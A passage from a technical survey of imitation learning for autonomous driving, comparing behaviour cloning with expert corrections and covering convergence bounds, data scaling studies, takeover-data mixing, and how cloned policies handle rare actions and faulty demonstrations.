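by at most three seconds of driving, and then averages the stretched profile with the planned one. Suppose the plan was 70 kilometres an hour, and the driver held 90 from the 100-metre mark to the 140-metre mark. On the next drive, the car speeds up from about the 80-metre mark and aims for roughly 80. If the driver steps in again, the system adjusts the profile again.

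In a moving simulator, 43 regular users of driver assistance drove a 4.5-kilometre country road several times, first with the ordinary controller and then with the adaptive one. The share of time they spent pressing a pedal fell from 22 to 12 per cent, and 40 of them rated the adapted speeds higher. Because everyone drove the ordinary version first, some of the change may come from practice. The share of time under any kind of intervention fell from 55 to 23 per cent, but part of that drop was automatic, because the adaptive controller kept earlier changes to the set speed and the ordinary one discarded them. The adaptive controller also learned from accidental pedal presses, and the drivers who made them found the resulting behaviour irritating and hard to undo.

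## How many rounds and how much data does each approach need?

Convergence can mean that a driving policy's training loss no longer falls with another pass through the same data, that its closed-loop performance no longer improves with more data or another round of corrections, or that takeovers have become rare. None of these guarantees the others. For example, takeovers can become rare because the driver has stopped paying attention.

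Researchers measure what behaviour cloning needs in hours of recordings, and what learning from corrections needs in rounds and expert labels. At ten observation-action pairs a second, an hour of recordings holds 36,000 pairs. Each round of corrections requires a car or a simulator, an expert to watch it and a training run, so a thousand corrected pairs can take far more resources to produce than a thousand recorded ones.

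### How many rounds the theory requires

The guarantee that Ross and colleagues proved for DAgger holds only after enough rounds. With losses of the shape that the proof assumes, the average error of DAgger's policies after $N$ rounds exceeds that of the best single policy in their class by an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/N$. This excess, repeated at every step, adds about $uT/N$ to the cost of a drive, where $u$ is the recovery cost, so $N$ has to be about $uT$ before the addition stops mattering. For the one-minute drive with $T=600$, that means about 600 rounds if $u$ is 1, and 6,000 for the lane-keeping car, where $u$ is 10.

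These figures assume that the car drives enough in every round to make the effect of chance negligible. With only a few drives per round, part of the measured error is due to chance, and that part shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The lane-keeping car then needs about $u^2T^2$ rounds, or 36 million. Ross and colleagues expect a finer proof to lower this number. SMILe, the method that did worse than DAgger on the kart track, needs about $T^2\log T$ rounds for its guarantee, or 2.3 million for the same drive.

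The experiments needed far fewer rounds than the formulas give. The kart stopped falling off its track after 15 rounds, with about 1,000 decisions per lap. The formulas cover the worst case, so they are a poor guide to how many rounds an engineer should plan for. They are more useful for showing that corrections work more slowly when drives are long or when even an expert can't quickly undo a mistake.

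### Counting drives or counting labels

Foster and colleagues showed that no method can improve on cloning in general if the expert's effort is measured in whole labelled drives. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, measured that effort in single labelled situations and reached a different conclusion.

In their algorithm, the current policy completes a drive, and the expert labels one moment of it, picked at random. The learner updates on that label before the next drive begins. Suppose the expert is deterministic and belongs to the policy class. After $m$ labels, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

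$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\ \le\ uT\,\frac{\log|\Pi|+2\log(1/\delta)}{m},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is again the number of policies in the class.

To compare this with cloning, suppose that a label costs $C$ times as much as one pair recorded from the expert's own driving. The price of $m$ labels then buys $Cm/T$ demonstrated drives. Foster's bound for that many drives is, apart from constants and logarithms,

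$$\frac{B\,T\log|\Pi|}{C\,m},$$

where $B$ is again the highest possible cost of one drive. Labels have the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $B/u$.

For the lane-keeping car, every step outside the lane has a cost of 1, so $B$ is 600 and $u$ is 10. A label may therefore take up to about sixty times as much expert effort as a recorded pair before cloning requires less effort overall. If the only cost is 1 for a crash, and one late decision can cause it, $B$ and $u$ are both 1. Corrections then have no advantage, because a label always takes at least as much effort as a recorded pair. Corrections save the most expert effort when mistakes are easy to repair.

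The two results are compatible because they measure the expert's work differently. When the expert labels all 600 steps of a drive, the learner cannot update until it has the whole batch, and Li and Zhang show that this delay increases the number of labels needed by a factor of $T$. With one label per drive, the learner can use each label immediately.

The bound leaves out the large amount of driving that this efficiency requires. Collecting 6,000 labels this way would take 6,000 separate drives, up to 100 hours on the road, with an update after each. A person would also have to judge isolated moments without feeling the car respond. The assumption that the policy class contains the expert is also doubtful for cars.

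Li and Zhang tested the idea on four simulated bodies in tasks of 1,000 steps, using trained networks as experts. On several tasks, their algorithm matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though the gain was smaller on the easier tasks. For the simulated walker, they suggest labels would still be worth collecting if each cost about three times as much as a recorded pair, a ratio far below sixty.

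They also analysed the order driving engineers use, with demonstrations first and corrections afterwards. This variant first discards every policy that contradicts the demonstrations and then collects labels. Its guarantee is not much worse than that of the better of the two sources alone, and in one constructed problem it needed less expert effort than either.

### Corrections that only give a direction

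A car that scores candidate paths with a short list of weights needs far less information than one that uses a neural network, because a takeover only has to adjust those few weights. Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) proved in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* that this kind of learning converges even if each correction shows only which way to change the motion, not how far.

Suppose the car plans its path past the van with a weight of 0.5 on clearance and 1.0 on smoothness. On the path it chooses, the benefit of slightly more clearance would exactly equal the penalty for lost smoothness. A driver who nudges the wheel to the left values clearance more than those weights imply. A nudge of any size therefore rules out every pair of weights in which clearance counts for half as much as smoothness or less.

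Each correction cuts the set of possible weights along a plane, and the method places its next estimate near the middle of what remains. With $r$ free weights, a cut through that estimate leaves at most a fraction $1-1/r$ of the volume. For five weights, about 100 corrections are enough to shrink the set to the volume it would have if it were one per cent as wide in every direction. This number doesn't depend on the length of the drive.

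The guarantee depends on every correction pointing in the right direction. One careless correction can permanently rule out the true weights. The guarantee also assumes that the weighted features can express what the driver wants, which is the weakness of objective revision in general.

### Where more recordings stop helping

In language models, error falls as a power of the amount of training data, so each doubling of the data cuts error by the same percentage. Between 2024 and 2026, several companies and universities tested whether the same holds for driving models trained by cloning.

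The open-loop answer is yes. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used about four million demonstrations from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, each around 27 seconds long, or more than 30,000 hours in all. They trained networks on subsets that began at 10,000 demonstrations, each until its training had fully converged. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path followed

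$$\text{error}=0.6833\,X^{-0.188},$$

where $X$ is the number of demonstrations and the error is normalised. Doubling the data lowers the error by about 12 per cent, and halving the error takes forty times as much data.

Closed-loop scores did not follow this curve. The team rebuilt 100 recorded scenes in three dimensions, so the camera views changed as the car moved, and scored each network on five qualities. Navigation and efficiency improved steadily. Safety and comfort rose quickly at first, then slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations (roughly 1,500 to 5,250 hours). The score for obeying traffic rules rose unevenly, and Zheng and colleagues point out that the cloning loss contains no rules, so the network has to infer them from examples. The test was small, and its scenes did not match those used for the open-loop measurements.

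In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained one simple design on ten datasets that doubled in size from 16 to 8,192 hours, recorded in more than ten countries. The open-loop error at the end of a three-second path kept falling, but slowly, and the last doubling reduced it from 0.936 to 0.912 metres. They estimated that reducing the error by a further 1 per cent would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 per cent about 29,000, and 5 per cent about 273,000. The true figures may be higher, because their formulas had underestimated the data needed at most of the sizes they could check. A larger image network needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's final error, which shows that data and network size have to grow together.

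The networks then drove in a simulator on two highway stretches with hardly any traffic, where the main task was to stay in the lane. The distance between failures, meaning departures from the drivable area, increased with up to 256 hours of training data, then stayed at about one kilometre even with 32 times as much data. A larger planning network did not increase it further, and neither did altering the training images to reduce the difference between real and simulated cameras.

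Naumann and colleagues attribute part of this to covariate shift and recommend DAgger-style corrections. Their result fits that explanation well, since more than 90 per cent of their data is lane keeping, which contains few recoveries. But their results come from two highway stretches in one simulator, which isn't enough to conclude that every cloned policy stops improving at 256 hours.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found a plateau, using a cloned policy that received the positions of surrounding vehicles instead of camera images and learned from recorded nine-second scenes. Its collisions, road departures and progress towards the goal levelled off after about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours. In the same simulator, a policy trained by reinforcement learning had much lower rates of collision and road departure, and after 1,000 scenes it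 made more progress than the cloned policy. The reinforcement learning policy could replay each scene many times and learn from the results of its own mistakes. This suggests that the cloned policy was limited more by a lack of experience of its own driving than by the number of scenes.

### Where more recordings keep helping

Two studies found no such ceiling. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 networks with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, using 447,000 hours of manual driving by safety drivers at the robotaxi company Waymo. The networks learned to predict the movements of several road users together, then were briefly retrained to follow a route. In thirty-second simulated drives, the number of failed scenes fell as training compute increased, following a power law. Compute was best used when the network grew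 about 1.5 times as fast as the dataset.

This is the largest study by far, but its definition of failure favours imitation. A scene counts as failed if the car causes a collision or travels a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver did. A policy could therefore score better by matching human speeds more closely without becoming safer. The networks also received processed descriptions of the road and its users, so they didn't have to learn perception. Because data, network size and computing power increased together, the result doesn't show how much the extra hours of data contributed.

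Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, offer a likely reason why some policies stop improving. They cloned an expert program in CARLA with two kinds of planner. One output a single best estimate. The other used diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into one of the plans that the training data make plausible. Suppose the expert sometimes waits behind the van and sometimes pulls out at once. A single estimate tends towards the average, creeping slowly into the oncoming lane, whereas a diffusion planner can commit to either waiting or pulling out.

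One study compared a single-estimate planner with a diffusion planner on Bench2Drive, repeatedly doubling the training set. The single-estimate planner was slightly better with little data, but its gains slowed after about 8,000 scenes. The diffusion planner's success rate kept rising by about the same amount with every doubling, up to the largest set. With that set, the diffusion planner reached a driving score of 88.11 and a success rate of 72.73 per cent. Some skills, such as giving way to an ambulance coming from behind, appeared only with the larger dataset.

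The policies that kept improving were the ones that could represent several good options, although the studies differ in too many ways to prove a general pattern. NVIDIA's network output one path, and Zheng and colleagues note that their own method regresses towards an average. Waymo's network learned a probability for each possible movement, drew 128 candidate plans and chose among them. This agrees with Foster's analysis, in which cloning avoids the worst growth of error by learning probabilities with the log loss.

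However, Bench2Drive's routes are short, so drift has little time to grow. Holtz and colleagues also randomly shifted the virtual cameras during training to teach recovery, as Pomerleau had done with his images. Their result shows that cloning with artificial recovery can keep improving with more data on short routes, but it doesn't contradict NVIDIA's measurement of a kilometre on long ones.

The choice of recordings can matter more than their number. Zheng and colleagues held the total at two million demonstrations but increased the examples of a rare kind of lane change, which their network planned badly, from 4,972 to 21,836. This cut the path error for that manoeuvre by a third. According to their curve relating average error to the amount of data, a reduction of that size would take about eight times as much overall data, or some 14 million more demonstrations. The comparison is rough,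 since the curve averages over all situations and this part of the study was open loop.

### How quickly corrections pay off

A small driving problem can take only a few hundred demonstrations. In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, Chernova and Veloso (2009) used a simulated highway where a car moved faster than the surrounding traffic and could only keep its lane or change to the next one. The car asked for a demonstration whenever it wasn't confident enough to act alone, and the teacher could also correct it after a wrong action. Using both methods, the car learned to drive without collisions from 547 demonstrations.

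One study compared the parts of its method with each other and with a teacher who chose what to demonstrate. Letting the car request demonstrations took fewer of them than leaving the choice to the teacher. Combining requests with corrections gave the best balance between the number of demonstrations and the number of wrong actions during learning. However, the car had few actions and no camera images to interpret, so it was much easier to teach than a modern driving network.

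Recent systems collect thousands of corrections. Liu and colleagues ran five rounds on Bench2Drive. In each round, the current policy drove the kinds of route on which it had scored below 60, while an expert program ran alongside. The program took over for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed from the policy's by more than 0.2. The rounds produced 8,596, 6,106, 5,799, 6,395 and 6,078 samples.

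The driving score rose from 61.82 to 71.39 over four rounds and then stopped improving. The success rate rose from 25.35 to 40.83 per cent. Imitation followed by preference training reached a driving score of 65.85 in a comparison that probably covers only the first round. If so, the next three rounds added another 5.5 points. The score also rose from 68.17 to 76.67 on a different test, a set of scenes with hidden hazards.

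Takeovers never became rare. The number of samples dropped from the first round to the second, then stayed near 6,000 even while the driving score was still rising. This may be partly because the team kept choosing difficult routes. Takeover counts measure progress only if the roads and the threshold for stepping in stay the same.

Gao and colleagues started from a much better cloned policy and collected about 50,000 samples in each of three rounds. About 40,000 recorded the expert program's driving, and the other 10,000 came from the second before a takeover. Those 10,000 had no expert action to copy, so the team used them to train only the policy's written explanation of its driving, with warnings such as the need to stop for the car ahead.

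| After round | Driving score | Success rate | Average time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cloning only) | 84.79 | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| 1 | 87.79 | 68.81% | 8.16 s |
| 3 | 89.72 | 73.73% | 8.08 s |

The time to collision is the distance to a road user ahead divided by the speed at which the gap closes, so a higher average means a larger safety margin. The average came close to its peak after one round and then stayed there, while the driving score and success rate kept improving. The car seems to have needed fewer rounds to learn to keep its distance than to learn to finish difficult routes.

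The expert's 40,000 samples amount to little more than half an hour of driving at twenty frames a second, if the team kept every frame, compared with the 215 hours used to train the cloned policy. The expert's takeovers and the reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes that followed together raised the driving score by three points.

Part of that advantage disappears in a comparison with cloning on more data. Holtz and colleagues trained a diffusion planner without any takeovers, and its driving score was within two points of what Gao and colleagues reached after three rounds. Its success rate was within one percentage point of theirs. Holtz and colleagues also found that repeated runs of the same system varied with a standard deviation of about one to two points. The networks, cameras and training routes differ, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better, but it does show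 that three rounds of takeovers and a larger, more varied set of demonstrations can produce similar results on this benchmark.

Human takeovers can help even without repeated rounds of data collection. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 11,162 recordings from production cars in three Chinese cities, each covering the 30 seconds before and after a takeover. Removing faulty data left about four million frames. They retrained the planning part of the network once and did not collect more data with the updated policy.

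On 587 scenes rebuilt from other takeovers, the success rate was 70.87 per cent before the update. Imitating the recorded driving raised it to 75.30 per cent, a gain of 4.43 points. The rate rose a further 6.30 points, to 81.60 per cent, when the team first replaced some of the recorded paths before each takeover with earlier or better ones. The other vehicles in these scenes repeated their recorded movements and couldn't react to the car, so the percentages may not carry over exactly to the road.

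### Why the gains stop

More rounds bring DAgger closer to the best single policy in its class, but they can't reduce that policy's own error, $\varepsilon_N$. A driving system can reach this limit after only a few rounds.

When the expert sees more than the learner, the learner's minimum achievable error rises, and more data can't lower it. For example, a pedestrian might stand hidden behind one parked van in fifty. The expert program brakes at 8 metres per second squared for that van and drives past the other 49, but all fifty scenes look the same to the learner's camera. With a squared loss, the learner's best possible output is the average, a deceleration of 0.16 metres per second squared, which is too weak to protect the pedestrian. Another ten thousand labels would only bring the network's output closer to 0.16.

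Gao and colleagues suspect that their later rounds were limited because their policy had one forward camera while the expert knew the whole scene. They suggest giving the policy wider views and using methods that bring the expert's knowledge closer to the learner's. They didn't test either remedy, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

The learner's design can also set the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute their plateau to their initial cloned network, which could detect traffic lights but had no explicit way to recognise their colour. A takeover at a red light is hard to learn from if the network can't tell red from green. The network also received route instructions as simple commands like "left", without points to aim for. Their car tended to stay still after stopping, and after all the rounds it still relied on a hand-written rule that pressed the accelerator when it had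 stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle in front.

The starting policy mattered more than the number of rounds. Gao and colleagues' policy scored 13 points higher before any corrections than Liu and colleagues' policy did after its last successful round. An engineer whose system has stopped improving may gain more from a better camera set-up or network than from a sixth round.

Longer training on closed-loop data does not always help. *Lao Siji* describes training openpilot's network further on the network's own simulated driving, under a limited computing budget. Neither a longer training run nor targets taken from the human recordings gave a clear gain. The paper also reports negative results for collecting more simulated driving and for selecting the training data differently.

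### How much of each batch should be corrections

There are far fewer corrections than original demonstrations, so engineers have to decide how often to train on each. Gao and colleagues tested several shares of takeover data in training, from 10 to 100 per cent. A 20 per cent share worked best, with a driving score of 87.25 before the reinforcement learning stage. Above that, the driving score and success rate gradually declined, and both were lowest when the network trained on takeover data alone.

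Drawing 20 per cent of the training samples from takeovers made each takeover frame appear about 15 times as often as an ordinary one. Each epoch, or training pass, drew 500,000 samples. Of these, 100,000 came from the 50,000 takeover frames, so each one appeared about twice. The other 400,000 came from 3.1 million ordinary frames, so each of those appeared 0.13 times on average. Over the eight epochs of a round, each takeover frame appeared about 16 times and each ordinary frame about once.

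Forgetting probably causes the decline above 20 per cent. Takeover data consist mostly of hard braking, restarts and evasive moves, and a network trained on little else loses some of its ordinary driving ability. Spencer and colleagues saw a mild form of this on their small car, where the policy trained mostly on recoveries steered jerkily. The best share of takeover data will depend on the number and variety of corrections. If a team keeps the takeovers from every round, the same 20 per cent is spread over more frames, and each frame counts for less in training.

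### Labels and rounds in each study

The table lists studies of both approaches. Their data amounts aren't directly comparable, because a frame from an emergency carries more information than a frame of straight road. Only the Bench2Drive results use the same test, and their scores before and after the corrections come from the same study.

| Study | Expert | Recorded driving | Corrections | Rounds | Closed-loop result |
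|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naumann and colleagues | People | Up to 8,192 hours | None | 0 | No gain beyond 256 hours |
| Zheng and colleagues | People | Up to about 30,000 hours | None | 0 | Safety gains slow between 1,500 and 5,250 hours |
| Jeon and colleagues | People | Up to about 225 hours | None | 0 | Plateau after about 50 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | People | 447,000 hours | None | 0 | Failures keep falling as training grows |
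| Holtz and colleagues | Program | Simulated scenes, 8,000 of them new | None | 0 | Driving score 88.11, no plateau with diffusion |
| Ross and colleagues, kart racing | Person | One lap | About 1,000 labels a round | 20 | No falls after round 15 |
| Chernova and Veloso | Person | None | 547 demonstrations | Continuous | No collisions |
| Pan and colleagues | Program | 3,000 pairs | 9,000 pairs | 3 | Every test run completed |
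| Kelly and colleagues | Person | 10,000 labels | Up to 2,000 labels a round | 5 | No collisions or road departures in about 1 km |
| Cai and colleagues | Person | None | 2,900 steps | Continuous | 76% of trips completed |
| Liu and colleagues | Program | Bench2Drive's base set | 26,896 samples | 4 | Driving score 61.82 to 71.39 |
| Gao and colleagues | Program | 215 hours | About 150,000 samples | 3 | Driving score 84.79 to 89.72 |
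| Ren and colleagues | People | Large fleet dataset | 4.0 million frames around 11,162 takeovers | 1 | Success rate 70.87% to 81.60% |

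## What does behaviour cloning do with rare actions?

A fleet that records thousands of hours of driving will capture some actions that hardly any driver takes. Some are appropriate, such as swerving around a ladder in the lane or braking hard because a child has run out. Others are errors, as when a hand slips on the wheel, a driver reading a message drifts towards the kerb, or a broken sensor records 30 degrees of steering while the wheel is straight. The swerve and the slip can be recorded as the same steering value paired with nearly the same image. The cloning loss depends only on these image-action pairs and on how many similar pairs the data contains.

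### One swerve in a hundred

Suppose 100 recorded situations look the same to a policy. In 99 of them the driver held the wheel straight, and in one the driver steered 30 degrees to the left. The policy has to give the same output in all 100, and that output depends on the training loss.

With squared error, the total for an output of $c$ degrees is

$$99c^2+(c-30)^2,$$

which is lowest at $c=0.3$. No driver steered 0.3 degrees. It is far too little to avoid a ladder, and on a clear road it is a steady pull to the left.

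With absolute error, the total is $99|c|+|c-30|$. Moving the output from 0 one degree towards the swerve adds 99 to the total and removes 1, so the best output is 0. It would still be 0 if the driver had steered 90 degrees instead of 30.

A policy with several modes gives each possible action its own probability. The log loss is lowest when the policy gives the swerve a probability of 1 per cent, the share of drivers who swerved. A car that always takes the most likely action never swerves, while one that samples from these probabilities ten times a second swerves on a clear road about once every ten seconds.

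A heavy-tailed loss, such as $\log\big(1+(c-a)^2/s^2\big)$, grows very slowly for large errors. Here $c$ is the model's output, $a$ is the driver's action, and $s$ is the size of an ordinary error, set to one degree. Under squared error, a driver 30 degrees from the output pulls on it 30 times as hard as a driver one degree away. Under the heavy-tailed loss, the distant driver pulls one-fifteenth as hard as the near one, and the best output is 0.0003 degrees.

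All four outputs would be the same if a sneeze, not a ladder, had caused the driver's action. If the policy can see the ladder, the outputs change because the policy can give one output for scenes with a ladder and another for clear roads. The last two columns of the table give the output in the ladder scenes.

| Loss | Ladder not visible | Ladder visible, all drivers swerve left | Ladder visible, half swerve left and half right |
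|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.3° left | 30° left | 0°, into the ladder |
| Absolute error | 0° | 30° left | Any angle between 30° left and 30° right |
| Several modes, likeliest taken | 0° | 30° left | 30° to one side |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.0003° left | 30° left | 30° to one side |

If a flexible network can see the ladder and trains for long enough, its action depends on how drivers who met a ladder behaved, not on how rare ladders are. Training with squared error can still cause a collision, because it averages a swerve left and a swerve right, either of which would avoid the ladder, into driving straight at it.

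*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) found this kind of averaging in nearly all the leading systems in the CARLA simulator, which slowed down by averaging several possible futures in their planned path. If the car might either wait or drive on, the average is a shorter path than driving on, so the car slows. Slowing down was often useful and contributed to the systems' good scores, but averaging a path to the left with one to the right has no such advantage.

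A driver's slip has no visible cause, so it will have little effect on a policy trained on plenty of similar recordings. With few recordings, a flexible network may associate the slip with whatever else was in the scene. If a red lorry happened to be in the next lane, the car may twitch beside red lorries until the training data include enough ordinary driving past them.

### When a visible cause is still too rare

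In *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025) study how rarity affects a policy that could in principle tell the situations apart. They treat a dataset as a mixture of behaviours, each in its own part of the range of situations, with behaviour $i$ making up a share $\rho_i$ of the pairs. For a simple linear policy, they prove that the learned parameter is $\sum_i\rho_i\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the parameter that would suit behaviour $i$ alone. The 0.3 degrees is the same kind of weighted average.

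A neural network isn't forced to average in this way, but a low average loss guarantees little about a rare behaviour. If training stops at an average loss $L$, the loss on a behaviour $i$ that makes up a fraction $\rho_i$ of the data can be as high as $L/\rho_i$. A behaviour that makes up 1 per cent of the data can therefore have a loss 100 times the average.

Parekh and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a block, always in plain view, from the left, middle or right of a table. They reduced the demonstrations for one region from 21 to 9 while keeping the total at 63. Success in that region fell significantly, whichever region they chose.

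*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens when the expert acts on something the policy can't see. The expert was a program that slowed for pedestrians still hidden behind a parked vehicle, so in the camera images it seemed to brake for no reason. The researchers changed the program to brake later and more sharply, once the pedestrian was in view about four metres ahead. Policies trained on the new data hit pedestrians about a quarter as often, although the expert's own collision rate didn't change.

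*LEAD* went further and made its expert ignore road users and traffic lights outside the policy's camera view. It also made the expert slower at night and more cautious in turns across traffic. The same network's driving score rose from 22.51 to 34.05 on routes of about two kilometres, but only from 83.56 to 84.94 on the short routes of Bench2Drive. The added caution may explain part of the gain, since *LEAD* made the changes together.

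### Cars that stop and stay

Moving off is a rare action for a car waiting at a red light. Codevilla and colleagues studied how behaviour cloning handles this action in their 2019 paper on the method's limits. They had an expert program drive around one simulated town and kept 100 hours of its driving. They then trained a network on these recordings, using absolute error as the loss. The network received one camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left".

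Their NoCrash test has 25 trips at each of three traffic levels, and a trip fails if the car has a significant collision or runs out of time. The team ran it in the training town and a second town, in familiar and unfamiliar weather. The figures below are the percentages of trips completed by networks trained on 10 and on 100 hours of driving data.

| Traffic | Training town and weather, 10 h | Training town and weather, 100 h | New town and weather, 10 h | New town and weather, 100 h |
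|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 97 | 96 | 91 | 55 |
| Regular | 83 | 87 | 57 | 43 |
| Dense | 43 | 42 | 25 | 13 |

Codevilla and colleagues found that training on ten times as much data made little difference in the conditions the network had trained on, and made driving worse when both the town and the weather were new. On empty streets in the new conditions, the share of trips that ran out of time rose from 4 to 42 per cent. With more data, more cars stopped and never accelerated again. The researchers call this the inertia problem.

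A cloned car can stay stopped when the light turns green for much the same reason that it keeps braking once it has started. A 30-second wait at a red light produces 300 training pairs with the speed at zero, and the expert presses the accelerator only in the last few. A policy that looked only at speed would therefore minimise absolute error by staying stopped. The speed is also easier to learn from than the traffic light, because it is given as an exact number while the light takes up only a few pixels.

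To weaken this link, the team also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which forced its image-processing layers to pick up cues such as free space ahead. In the new town and weather, this raised the share of completed trips from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, but some cars still stopped and never restarted.

More data did not always make cloning worse. In the new town under familiar weather, the networks trained on 10 and 100 hours did about equally well. All the recordings came from one small town, so the extra 90 hours added little variety. Among networks trained from random parameters instead of pre-trained on photographs, the 100-hour version did best, but it still did worse than the pre-trained 10-hour version, especially in dense traffic.

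The car also reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were common in the training data.

Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network twelve times with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the examples. By their measure, the success rate varied by 23 per cent on empty streets and 42 per cent in dense traffic. Pre-training on photographs cut these figures to 4 and 38 per cent. Of two networks that differed only in the seed, one tended to run into other vehicles and the other often stopped without reason.

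A likely explanation is that driving in dense traffic depends on a few decisive frames, so chance has more influence on what the network learns from them. Newer systems, such as the one Holtz and colleagues trained repeatedly, vary less overall.

### Rare scenes in recent systems

The inertia problem persists in networks newer than those of 2019. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists it among the continuing hazards of imitation learning. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes a version at speed, where a network relies on the car's current motion and plans to continue it, which can be fatal when a sudden obstacle calls for an emergency manoeuvre.

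The road layout can also cause bias. In a case study in *CausalVAD* (2026), a car in the next lane begins to cut in. Cars on straight lanes nearly always go straight, so the baseline planner gives too little weight to the other car's sideways movement and keeps to a straight path that risks a collision. *CausalVAD* reduces the error by subtracting the part of each vehicle's description that reflects only the straight lane.

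Restarting has remained difficult in other ways too. The openpilot adaptation in *Lao Siji* does start moving again, but its final policy drove into crossing traffic in 8 of its 12 front collisions at stops and at starts from a stop line. Removing one block of extra imitation samples from its training raised its closed-loop score by 0.033, so more imitation did not help there either. *RoCA* (2025) compares several planners on rare scenes from a public dataset. When the car had to resume from a stop, their average path errors ranged from 0.80 to 1.75 metres. The network's design matters, though these are open-loop figures from a handful of scenes.

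In *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Waymo measured how rare such scenes are. It used rules and a language model to search 6.4 million miles of driving logs for construction zones, debris, animals, falling cyclists and similar events, which left 6,888 miles. People then rejected about 70 per cent of that, leaving 0.03 per cent of the original distance. By the bound of Parekh and colleagues, a cloned policy's loss on a behaviour that makes up 0.03 per cent of its training data could be more than 3,000 times its average loss.

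The resulting dataset has 4,021 clips. Trained raters grade three possible paths from 0 to 10, starting at 10 and deducting two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or poor progress. A policy earns the grade of a path it stays close to, and less as it moves away. Xu and colleagues chose this as the main score over distance from the driver's path because several responses to debris may be good, and the recorded one is just one of them.

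Across 19 systems, average distance from the driver's path was only mildly related to this score. One system was among the best on distance and near the bottom on the raters' grades. Fine-tuning a baseline network on the rare clips raised its grade only from 7.14 to 7.22. Among three systems with similar language models, the best (7.99) used the raters' grades as a reward in reinforcement learning, the second (7.74) used no reinforcement learning, and the worst (7.56) used distance from the recorded path as its reward. Their training data also differed, so the reward may not be the only cause.

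### Giving rare cases more weight

The obvious remedy is to train on rare cases more often or, equivalently, to multiply their loss. This works when the policy's inputs show why the action was right, but otherwise it is worse than doing nothing. Suppose an engineer gives the one swerve in the earlier example as much total weight as the 99 straight drives. A policy trained with squared error will then steer 15 degrees on every clear road. If the 30-degree swerve was a slip, half of the training weight is now on a mistake.

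Weighting behaviours equally also assumes that they are equally hard to learn. In an example from Parekh and colleagues, a robot learns to throw a ball at a moving target and to drop one into a large bin. With equal weights, it may learn to drop well but throw badly, and training long enough to fix the throw can make it overfit the drop. Training can instead put more weight on whichever behaviour is furthest from its target loss, but if a target is too low, the robot neglects the other behaviours. In Parekh and colleagues' framework, a person's mistakes can also form a separate behaviour, and equal weighting would give those mistakes as much weight as any other behaviour.

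Weighting actions by rarity can make driving worse even when the demonstrations are perfect. Zimmerlin and colleagues trained a network to choose among eight target speeds and gave rarer speeds more weight. A frame with a target of 16 metres a second counted about 16 times as much as one with a target of zero. Removing the weights raised the driving score from 82 to 85 over three training runs. Zero was the most common target, but it included stopping for pedestrians as well as sitting at red lights. The researchers believe the low weight taught the network to skip short stops.

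They had more success with a rule that kept every frame in which the target speed or the direction of the path differed noticeably from the previous frame, plus a random 14 per cent of the others. This halved the dataset, and the score on the official test routes rose from 5.2 to 5.6. The rule keeps the moment when the expert decides to brake and drops most of the waiting. It would also keep every slip in human recordings, because a slip is a sudden change.

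Selecting by scene is safer, as Zheng and colleagues did with rare lane changes. Across the two kinds they studied, doubling the examples cut the path error by 10 to 17 per cent, and quadrupling them cut it by 23 to 33 per cent. *FlowDrive* (2025) clusters the recorded paths and reweights the clusters, which needs no scene labels but is closer to selecting by action. Giving some examples more weight also leaves less for the rest, and Gao and colleagues found that ordinary driving got worse once takeovers made up more than a fifth of the training samples.

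### Removing suspect demonstrations

Engineers can also try to find the faulty demonstrations and discard them. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tested seven automatic filters on a simulated robot arm that carries an object to a goal. Bedi damaged 40 per cent of the demonstrations, hid the labels from the filters, and trained a new policy on what each filter kept.

In one test, the damaged demonstrations had shaky movement, tremor or a recording cut short. A standard outlier detector found nearly all of them, and filtering them out raised the policy's success rate from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent, close to the 72.0 per cent reached with a perfect filter. These rates varied a lot between training runs. In the other test, each damaged demonstration contained one wrong action at a decisive moment, when the arm let go of the object on the way. The table gives the results for that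 test. Detection is the probability that a filter ranks a random good demonstration above a random damaged one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Filter | What it compares | Detection | Success of the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.0% |
| Smoothness | How smoothly the arm moves | 0.24 | 27.3% |
| Outlier detector | Summary statistics of the actions | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Agreement with the average | Where the arm went, against the whole dataset | 0.76 | 37.3% |
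| Nearest neighbours | Where the arm went, against the most similar demonstrations | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Perfect filter | The hidden labels | – | 62.7% |

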